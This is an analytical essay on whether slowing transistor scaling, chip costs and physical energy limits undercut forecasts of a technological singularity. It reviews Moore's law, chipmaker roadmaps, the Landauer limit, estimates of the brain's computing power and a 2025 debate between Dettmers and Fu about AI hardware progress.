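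According to Markov, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it needed awkward cooling. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps a second. The industry's roadmap had at first predicted 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004 and at only a little over 6 GHz twenty years later.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so two slow processors at a low voltage can do the work of one fast processor with less energy, if the job can be split evenly between them. But heat per unit area rises even at a fixed clock speed, as the last column of the table shows. In 2014 Markov wrote that this heat would soon force designers to keep 99% of a chip switched off at any moment. His prediction was too pessimistic for AI chips, which keep much of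 their circuitry busy at once, though some now draw over 1,000 watts.

### Variation, wires and memory

Transistors also differ more from one another as they shrink. Chipmakers tune silicon by adding atoms of other elements, typically about one for every 1,000 cubic nanometres. A cube of silicon 100 nm on each side then contains about 1,000 of these atoms, and the number varies randomly by about 3% between cubes. A 20 nm cube contains about eight, and the number varies by about 35%. Neighbouring transistors can therefore switch on at noticeably different voltages, and the designer has to raise the supply voltage until the worst transistor works. Newer designs leave the channel almost free of added atoms, which removes most of this problem, but uneven edges and thicknesses still make transistors differ.

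Wires get worse as they shrink. A wire half as wide and half as tall has four times the resistance per unit of length. The delay along it depends on resistance multiplied by capacitance. If the wire is also half as long, its total resistance doubles and its capacitance halves, so the delay stays the same while the transistors at each end get faster. In very thin copper the resistance rises even more, because electrons in copper travel about 40 nm between collisions, and in a wire 10 or 15 nm wide they keep hitting the sides. Markov says copper wires can be fast or dense, but not both. By the time he wrote, chips had as many as 16 layers of wiring, with some wires 32 times thicker than others.

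The worst case is SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip as the processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, which must be closely matched for the cell to work reliably, so it suffers most from random variation. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), TSMC's densest SRAM cell has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres through the "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm" generations. TSMC began producing the first in 2020 and the last in 2025. The next full generation, due in 2028, should bring the cell below 0.017 square micrometres, a reduction of about 19%.

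The density of the memory as a whole has risen a little faster than that of the cells, because TSMC has packed the circuits around them more tightly. Semiconductor Digest gives about 38 million bits per square millimetre for the "2 nm" generation, and TSMC's figure for 2028 is 48 million. But over the same eight years, Moore's law would have multiplied the density by 16.

### What "2 nm" measures

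Nothing on a "2 nm" chip has to be 2 nm long. Soft Machines' blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* explains that chip generations were once named after the length of the gate. This stopped when transistors changed shape, and the name is now a marketing device. Engineers get a better idea of size from two distances: the gate pitch, from one gate to the next, and the metal pitch, from one wire to the next in the densest layer. Multiplying them gives a rough minimum area for a transistor.

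| Name | First production | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 45 nm | 2007 | 160 | 160 | 25,600 |
| Intel 22 nm | 2011 | 90 | 80 | 7,200 |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 70 | 52 | 3,640 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2018 | 54 | 36 | 1,944 |
| TSMC N3 ("3 nm") | 2022 | 45 | 23 | 1,035 |
| Intel 18A ("1.8 nm") | 2025 | 50 | 32 | 1,600 |

If the names were real lengths, going from 45 nm to 3 nm would have cut the area to 1/225. Calculated from the pitches, the area fell to about 1/25. Intel's 18A (the letter stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre) has wider pitches than TSMC's "3 nm" process, partly because Intel moved some of the wiring elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, 18A's standard building blocks are 160 to 180 nm tall. Such comparisons are now harder for outsiders because, as SemiWiki complains, manufacturers'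 conference papers rarely include the most important pitches.

Soft Machines plots the same product for each generation since 1994. Density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002, and then its growth slowed slightly. A new transistor shape kept density close to the trend for another decade or so, but the curve clearly levels off by the "2 nm" generation.

### New shapes

Most of the recent gains came from improving the gate's control of the channel. In the older flat transistor, the gate touches the channel on only one side. When the gate is very short, the drain's voltage starts to control the far end of the channel, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. In Intel's 22 nm generation, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. This design allowed shorter gates without more leakage, and a tall fin also carries more current without taking up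 more area.

TSMC's "2 nm" generation, N2, goes further with a design called gate-all-around. Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, describes the channel as a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, each completely surrounded by the gate. The gate can't cover any more sides of the channel, so this line of improvement is nearly finished.

Another change moves the power supply. Chips used to carry power and signals through the same crowded layers of wire above the transistors. Intel's 18A feeds power in from the back of the wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which manufacturers build many chips at once, and leaves the front for signals. Intel claims this shrinks a block of circuitry by up to 11% and keeps the voltage much steadier. Designers can make this saving in area only once, because the power wires are then already off the front.

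The next design stacks one transistor on top of another. Logic circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, in which one switches on when the other switches off, so stacking each pair roughly halves the area. The Belgian research institute imec proposed this in 2018, and the chipmakers now have working samples. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Samsung presented stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 42 nm, and Intel presented circuits at 45 nm. SemiWiki reports an earlier TSMC version at 48 nm. The transistors in these laboratory devices are hardly any closer together than those in TSMC's "3 nm" process, which reached 45 nm in 2022, so nearly all of the gain comes from stacking.

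Soft Machines reports that the 2023 edition of the industry's international roadmap projects that stacked pairs of transistors will arrive in 2031 and that dimensions will not shrink further after that. Any later increase in density would have to come from adding more layers.

Another material might replace silicon in transistor channels. The VLSI Symposium's programme also includes imec transistors with channels of molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide, which form sheets only a few atoms thick. In principle, such thin channels allow shorter gates, but imec's contacts are still 50 nm apart, so these transistors do not yet pack more densely than silicon ones.

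### Earlier announcements of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In 1999 the Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in the journal *Science* that the industry had no known solution to several problems with further shrinking, including insulators that were getting too thin. The hafnium insulator, which addressed that problem, arrived eight years later.

Another supposed limit was the wavelength of the light that prints circuits. Markov calculates that ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm should not form spots smaller than about 69 nm. Manufacturers still used it down to the 14 nm generation, by distorting the stencils to cancel the blur and printing each layer in several passes.

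Other predictions have done better. The last edition of an earlier industry roadmap, published in 2016, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021. Gate pitches did nearly stop shrinking around then, though density kept rising through better layouts and finer wiring. Kurzweil's deadline of 2019 was also fairly close, if taken as a forecast about dimensions. By 2022 the heads of two chip companies, each with a commercial interest in the question, disagreed publicly about whether Moore's law still held. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, called it dead, while Pat Gelsinger of Intel, which makes its own, said it was alive and well.

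Moore never claimed that his law would last indefinitely. In 1965 he projected the trend only ten years ahead, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time from one year to two. In 2005 he expected the law to hold for another 10 to 20 years, and in 2015 he expected it to end within about a decade.

He was sceptical about the singularity too. In 2008 he told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he did not think it likely, at least for a long time. His reason was that evolution had given people much more than intellect, such as skilled hands, and he could not see machines closing the whole gap. That is a reasonable doubt about robots, but it has nothing to do with transistors and does not answer Good, whose argument needs only a machine that is better at intellectual work.

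The record of past predictions is a good reason to distrust any exact date for the end of shrinking. It is weaker evidence that shrinking will continue, because many of the pessimists were right about the barrier they described. Silicon dioxide stopped getting thinner, and clock speeds stalled. Engineers got past these barriers by changing something else, and they have fewer things left to change. The slowdown already shows in manufacturers' own figures.

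### What the chipmakers plan

Three companies lead the production of advanced chips. TSMC started volume production on its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025. Intel has its 18A process in high-volume production, and an improved version, 18A-P, was in trial production by June, according to Intel (2026). TecnoAndroid's *TSMC, processo A16 a 1,6 nm pronto* (2026) reports that Samsung has made "2 nm" chips since late 2025.

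TSMC's A16, which adds power delivery through the back of the chip to the company's "2 nm" technology, is almost ready. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, a TSMC executive says the process will be ready in 2026 but he expects volume production in 2027. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, puts the start of volume production around the turn of the year and the first products about a year later.

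After that, TSMC plans A14, which it expects to fit about 20% more onto a chip than N2 and to enter volume production in 2028. It plans to follow this in 2029 with A13, which saves another 6% of area (TSMC, 2026). Intel has moved its next process, 14A, forward from 2029 to 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028*. International Business Times Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (2026) reports that Samsung postponed its "1.4 nm" process from 2027 to 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, IBM, and Samsung to present their next-gen CFET transistor innovations* cites an imec roadmap that has stacked transistors in widespread production around 2032 if all goes well.

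| Process | Volume production | Expected gain in density |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | Since late 2025 | At least 15% over N3 |
| Intel 18A | Under way | 30% over Intel 3 |
| Samsung 2 nm | Since late 2025 | About 5% less area than its 3 nm process |
| TSMC A16 | Around the end of 2026, or 2027 | 8–10% over N2P, an improved N2 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | About 20% over N2 |
| Intel 14A | 2028 | About 30% over 18A |
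| TSMC A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| Stacked transistors | About 2031–2032 | Roughly double |

These are the companies' own figures, and the rows for future processes are targets. Even so, they fall far short of Moore's law. TSMC's N3 went into production in late 2022, and A14 should follow in late 2028. Over those six years, two density gains of 15% and 20% compound to 38%, while doubling every two years would give an eightfold increase. At TSMC's rate, density takes about 13 years to double. If stacked transistors arrive on time in 2032 and double the density at once, the average from 2022 to 2032 improves to a doubling every six and a half years.

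In June, IBM (2026) announced a "0.7 nm" stacked design with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. This is almost twice the density of its 2021 test chip, so even in the laboratory one doubling took about five years. The Next Web (2026) points out that the promised gains in speed and efficiency are projections from research, and that no product exists yet. Moving from research to production is also slow. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a new generation now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume production (quoted in TrendForce, 2026).

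### What smaller transistors cost

Moore's 1965 article was about cost as much as size. He noticed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. For decades, transistors became cheaper as they shrank, and Moravec and Kurzweil relied on this trend.

The equipment has since become very expensive. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which the machines produce from a hot metal plasma and focus entirely with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and Soft Machines puts the price at more than $100 million each. The newest type costs about €345 million, according to TecnoAndroid. TSMC says it can make A16 without the newest type, while Intel has made it central to its plans for 14A.

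Chip factories have also become more expensive. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, or rises a thousandfold in 40 years. In 2025 TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Few companies can spend on that scale. GlobalFoundries, once a rival to TSMC, gave up on its "7 nm" process in 2018.

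The cost per transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so shrinking transistors saves money only if that number grows faster than the price. IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027 alone. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press estimates have put a "3 nm" wafer at about $20,000 and a "2 nm" wafer at about $30,000. If those are right, the price rose by 50% for 15% more density, and each transistor became about 30% more expensive.

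Part of the price increase is probably profit rather than higher production cost, though, because TSMC has little competition and more orders than it can fill. Prices may also fall as the process matures. Customers are paying for lower power use as well as density. TSMC says that N2 uses 25–30% less power than the previous generation at the same speed, and it promises a similar saving for A14. Together the two steps would roughly halve the power needed for the same work, which is worth paying for in a data centre short of electricity.

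So a sceptic's argument holds even if transistors keep shrinking, as long as each doubling of density takes about a decade and no longer makes transistors much cheaper. There is good evidence for both conditions. Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires $1,000 to buy a billion times as much computing then as it will in the early 2030s. At the pace of TSMC's current plans, transistor density would double about once in that time.

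## How far are today's chips from the limits set by physics?

Conventional chips can probably become about 200 times more energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, before they reach a practical limit. The fourth premise of the miniaturisation objection is that the computing power available by then will be too little for a singularity. Whether this is true depends on how much computing human-level thought requires, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100 million. A single H100 already matches a brain by the lower estimates, but it would take a million H100s to match the highest estimate.

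Energy is a useful measure because cooling limits how much power a chip can use, and because electricity would still cost money even if chips were free. The unit is the joule (J), the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. A chip's efficiency is the number of floating-point operations it performs per joule (FLOP/J).

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before.

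1. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Its entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
3. An amount of heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T.
4. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and Q must be at least kT ln 2.

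At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit. Markov reports that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

AI chips do much of their work on short numbers. An operation on two 4-bit numbers takes in eight bits and may return only four, and the steps in between discard more. If each operation erases about ten bits, it must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J as heat, so one joule allows at most about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

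Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and draws up to 1,400 watts, which gives 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The Landauer limit is about three million times higher. Such comparisons depend on the number format. The H100 performs only 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers, and each of those operations involves more computation than a 4-bit one.

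### Why chips can't get close to the limit

Much of the gap comes from the need for reliability. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and the chance that random heat carries an electron over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At 10 kT it is about 1 in 22,000, still hopeless for a chip with billions of transistors. At 40 kT it is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, therefore allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ J for each switch of a transistor, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. (CMOS is the name of the standard design of silicon chips.)

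One operation also takes many switches. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time. Real chips also need circuits for control and other kinds of work. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit operations, that third is still about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

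Wires use more energy than the transistors need in principle. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its capacitance and to the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a given length of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The H100 has roughly 240 nm of wire to charge per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that much wire takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, or 8,000 times the Landauer limit.

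Moving data over longer distances takes even more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² J, the energy of seven 16-bit operations on the H100. Designers can fetch data less often by using each number many times once it arrives, but they can't avoid fetching it altogether.

### A ceiling for conventional silicon

To estimate how far ordinary chips can improve, Ho and colleagues add the energy of the switches to the energy of the wires:

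E = NQ + NCLV²

Here N is the number of switches per operation, each of which charges one wire. Q is the energy per switch, C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the length of each wire and V the supply voltage. Nobody knows how far these quantities can be improved, so the paper gives each a range.

| Quantity | Pessimistic end | Optimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 3,000 | 30 |
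| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads (as today) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads |
| Length of each wire | 190 nm | 12.5 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.6 V | 0.1 V |

They then drew thousands of random combinations, treating each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, they assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, the limit is about 207 times the H100's energy efficiency, with a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

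| | Operations per joule | Number format |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 16-bit |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 4-bit |
| Ceiling for conventional silicon | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 16-bit |
| Ceiling for conventional silicon | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4-bit |
| Landauer limit with ten erasures | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4-bit |

The central figure may be too optimistic. It excludes most of the energy used to fetch data from memory, and it depends on wires becoming much shorter, although the distance between transistors has nearly stopped falling. If wires stay 190 nm long with today's capacitance, the voltage falls only to 0.6 V, and each operation takes 300 switches, then the ceiling drops to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only about 23 times the efficiency of Blackwell Ultra.

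Lowering the voltage would help most, because going from 0.6 V to 0.1 V cuts energy use by a factor of 36. But because of the 60 mV floor on switching, a transistor at 0.1 V would carry only about 46 times as much current when on as when off. Circuit studies have found that the most efficient voltage is closer to 0.2 V, because circuits run more slowly at low voltages and leak for longer during each operation.

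The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2043. The date would be about 2037 at the low end of the range and 2049 at the high end. Someone aged 30 in 2026 will therefore probably live to see conventional chips stop becoming more efficient.

Electricity would then limit how cheap computing could get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the H100 were free, computing on it would be only about eleven times cheaper.

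This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's date of 2045, when $1,000 is supposed to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. At the efficiency ceiling for conventional silicon, even with 4-bit numbers, a machine that fast would draw 21 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, and its electricity would cost about $2 million an hour. Kurzweil also assumes a billion such machines, which together would use more than 100 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even at the Landauer limit, with ten erasures per operation, they would need about 150 times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources. Kurzweil knew about the heat problem and proposed reversible computing to solve it.

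### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate avoids this. It has three inputs and three outputs, and it passes two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs, so no information is lost.

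A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would generate heat again. Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this in 1973. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory to hold the intermediate results.

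The hardware also has to recover the electrical energy it uses. Ordinary chips charge and discharge their wires suddenly, which turns all of the energy into heat. A circuit that raises and lowers the voltage gradually can return most of the energy to the supply, and doubling the time taken roughly halves the loss. Such a circuit is slower, so doing the same work in the same time takes more chips. Markov was sceptical that reversible logic would save energy in conventional chips, because 30–60% of their energy goes into wires and the amplifiers along them. Sending a bit down a wire erases nothing, so reversible gates would not remove that loss unless the wires were charged gradually too.

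By 2014 researchers had built small-scale reversible superconducting circuits that released less heat than the Landauer limit at their operating temperature of about 4 kelvin. But Markov found that they did not seem to scale up and were no more practical than other refrigerated circuits. Removing one joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work in a room at 300 kelvin. In an early demonstration in 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported recovering some of the energy used by a silicon test chip that works at room temperature. Nobody has yet built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary chips on useful work.

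New chip technology usually takes decades to reach the market. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) find that six major improvements to transistors and the tools that make them each took about 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production. If reversible chips took as long, starting from 2025, they would reach mass production between 2037 and 2065. This is probably too late for Kurzweil's date but could still be within a lifetime.

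Physics sets a much higher limit that applies to any computer. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A computer would reach this only by turning its entire mass into energy and using all of it to compute, and nobody knows how to build one. The limit is some 34 orders of magnitude above a current chip, so it can't be used to predict whether or when a singularity will happen.

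### How much computing does a brain do?

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought doesn't require much energy. It is much harder to say how many operations a second a computer would need to do the same work.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He puts most weight on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range that includes Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at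 under 10%.

The upper figure comes partly from the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. The brain can therefore perform at most that many operations a second if each erases at least one bit, or about 7 × 10²⁰ if each erases ten. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

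In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, the AI researcher Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain's computing is equivalent to at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. He argued that earlier estimates treated neurons as much simpler than they are. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites, which can produce their own electrical spikes before the cell fires. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small neural network with several layers. In his account, almost all of the brain's computing happens in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where 100 million Purkinje cells each have about 1,000 dendrites and 100,000 connections.

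Dettmers's high total depends on how he multiplied these numbers. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, points out that multiplying connections by branches allows an operation for every possible pair, although each connection sits on only one branch. A simulation could add up the effects on each branch and then combine the branches, with far less work. Dettmers also paired five recent moments at each connection with five at each branch, but a simulation could keep a running state and update it. Most connections are also silent at any given moment. Together these corrections reduce the figure about 50,000-fold, to around 2 × 10¹⁶. Byrnes warns against treating the result as an estimate in its own right, but wrote in December 2025 that he was more confident than ever in the criticism.

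Energy use is another reason to doubt the high figure. If a 20-watt brain performed 10²¹ operations a second, each would use about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ J, only six or seven times the Landauer limit for a single bit. Dettmers thought the true number of operations was higher still, which would put neurons even closer to the limit. He could answer that simulating a physical process, such as the weather, may take far more operations than the process itself performs. But then the figure measures the computation needed to simulate neurons in detail, and a machine may be able to think without doing that.

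The large share he gives to the cerebellum also weakens his argument. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one. She had moderate difficulty with movement and only mild mental impairment. If most of the 10²¹ operations happen in the cerebellum, most of them can't be essential to thinking.

Dettmers considers it arrogant to expect programmers to need less computing than the brain uses, since evolution strongly favoured an efficient brain. That is a fair warning about building things out of neurons, but the brain also evolved to control a body, see, smell and keep working through injury. An AI that does accounts needs few of those abilities.

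The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of figure. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts and that electricity costs ten cents per kWh. Companies first built data centres with 100,000 H100s in 2024.

| Computing power of one brain (FLOP/s) | H100s per brain | Electricity per hour | Brains matched by 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low end) | 0.01 | Less than a cent | 10 million |
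| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 1 | 7 cents | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high end) | 100 | $7 | 1,000 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 1 million | $70,000 | 0.1 |

Carlsmith's figures imply that the computing power for human-level thought already exists in large quantities, so the fourth premise fails if human-level AI is enough to start a singularity. If Dettmers's figure is right, even chips 207 times more efficient would let the same data centre match only about 20 brains for the same electricity. A runaway based on so few artificial researchers would be implausible, and the premise would look strong. Carlsmith's range is better supported, though neuroscientists have not settled the question.

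Matching the brain requires memory as well as operations per second. If each of 10¹⁴ connections needs one byte of storage, the brain holds about 100,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. Storing that much would take more than 1,000 of the chips, although many copies of an AI can use the same stored numbers. Carlsmith also stresses that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition system took about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify a single picture.

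### Could human-level AI cost less than a person?

An AI can be worth using even if it is less efficient than a brain. At ten cents per kWh, $25 pays for an hour of electricity for a 250-kilowatt machine, which uses 12,500 times as much power as a brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the H100 is only 35 times less efficient, and $25 would easily cover the difference. It would not if the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, because the H100 is then 35 million times less efficient.

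Hippke argues in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* that electricity will be too expensive for a singularity. That conclusion also depends on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. He starts from the Landauer limit but assumes a cost of about one euro for 10²² operations. At ten cents per kWh, this means 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is almost exactly the 16-bit ceiling for conventional silicon and about five orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. At his price, an hour of thought costs less than a tenth of a cent at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and €360 at 10²¹ FLOP/s.

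Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most detailed pessimistic estimate of what AGI would cost to run. Sanders works at OpenAI and has a doctorate in applied physics. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and put its chance of arriving by 2043 at 0.4%. They multiplied ten probabilities to get this figure, including those of avoiding wars and pandemics. They give AGI, if someone invents it, a 16% chance of costing less than $25 an hour to run, which is one of the lowest of the ten probabilities.

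They start by estimating that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They reason that a neuron is about 1,000 times more complex than the usual estimates assume, because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to predict one neuron's signals. They add a factor of 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. At $2.50 an hour per H100, a machine that powerful would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

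They accept that AGI may need much less or much more computing than a brain, and spread their probability evenly over ten levels. They also expect chips to deliver 10 to 100 times as much computing per dollar by 2043. Combining these estimates gives the 16%.

| Computing AGI needs (FLOP/s) | Chance that it needs this much | Improvement in chips that counts as enough | Chance of that improvement | Contribution to the total |
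|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | More than 10,000-fold | About 0% | About 0% |

The result is sensitive to rounding. At the paper's prices, a tenfold improvement would bring the cost of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to exactly $25 an hour, but this is rounded to $30 in the table and treated as a failure. The same happens at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Counting those cases as successes raises the total from 16% to about 25%.

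Later costs fit their assumption about hardware but suggest that their estimate of the computing AGI needs was too pessimistic. In 2025 several cloud companies rented out H100s for $2 to $3 an hour, close to the assumed $2.50. That November, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest AI models at the time, at $25 per million tokens of output. A token is about three-quarters of a word, and a copy that writes 50 tokens a second nonstop costs $4.50 an hour. Reading long documents costs extra and can multiply the bill several times.

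At $2.50 an hour per H100, $4.50 an hour pays for fewer than two chips, so Claude Opus 4.5 ran on less than 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s unless Anthropic was selling at a loss. The model was not AGI by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, since there was plenty of valuable work it could not do, so its price does not settle how much AGI would cost. But it did a good part of a programmer's job with about one 500,000th of the computing power in their higher figure for the brain. Their decision to place half of their probability at 10²¹ FLOP/s or more now looks hard to defend. Spreading that half evenly over the lower levels raises their 16% to about 31%, or to about 51% if exactly $25 counts as cheap enough.

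## Can AI chips improve if transistors barely shrink?

AI chips bought at the end of 2025 did about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as those bought at the start of 2023. Transistor density explains little of this gain, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips have only about 30% more transistors per square millimetre than its H100. The second premise of the miniaturisation objection, that growth in computing rests on shrinking transistors, was therefore mostly false for those years. It could become true again, because many of the improvements that replaced shrinking are one-time gains.

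The researchers Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu argued about this in December 2025. Dettmers, who made the high 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power, is known for methods that let AI models run on numbers stored in fewer bits. Fu leads the team at the cloud computing company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Both know the hardware well, though Fu's employer sells the kind of optimisation he recommends.

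### Dettmers's argument

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers reasons roughly as follows:

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to the place where it does arithmetic before it can combine them.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper, but they help less with moving data.
3. Performance per cost peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, faster transfer circuits, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
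4. That list is now used up. Better ways of connecting the chips in a rack will help for a while and run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Each equal step of progress in AI takes a multiplication of resources. Better chips used to supply it at a roughly steady cost. Without them, costs must grow exponentially, which leaves one or two years of scaling, meaning progress from using more computing power.

A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies whole grids of numbers, which is most of what AI models do. In one step, the first version could multiply two 4 × 4 grids and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core does one of each. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it.

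The evidence for the second step is good. Processors keep copies of data in small memories called caches, and Dettmers points out that bigger caches are slower, even when they use the same technology, because the data are further away. The computer architect John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, cites measurements in which one access to a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit multiplication took about one picojoule. Memory has improved since, but fetching a number from it still takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on that number.

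Dettmers's history is less accurate. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) date Nvidia's first 16-bit circuits and high-bandwidth memory to 2016 and its first tensor cores to 2017. Half of the features on his list therefore arrived before the peak he says they followed.

The claim in his title also depends on defining AGI to include physical work, and he expects robots to improve slowly because data about the physical world are expensive to collect. The argument about chips doesn't depend on his claim about robots.

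### How much of a chip goes unused?

Fu answered a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading companies use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed when they train a model, and often less than 10% when they run it. He cites the training of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. He thinks better software could bring the next tenfold gain on existing hardware.

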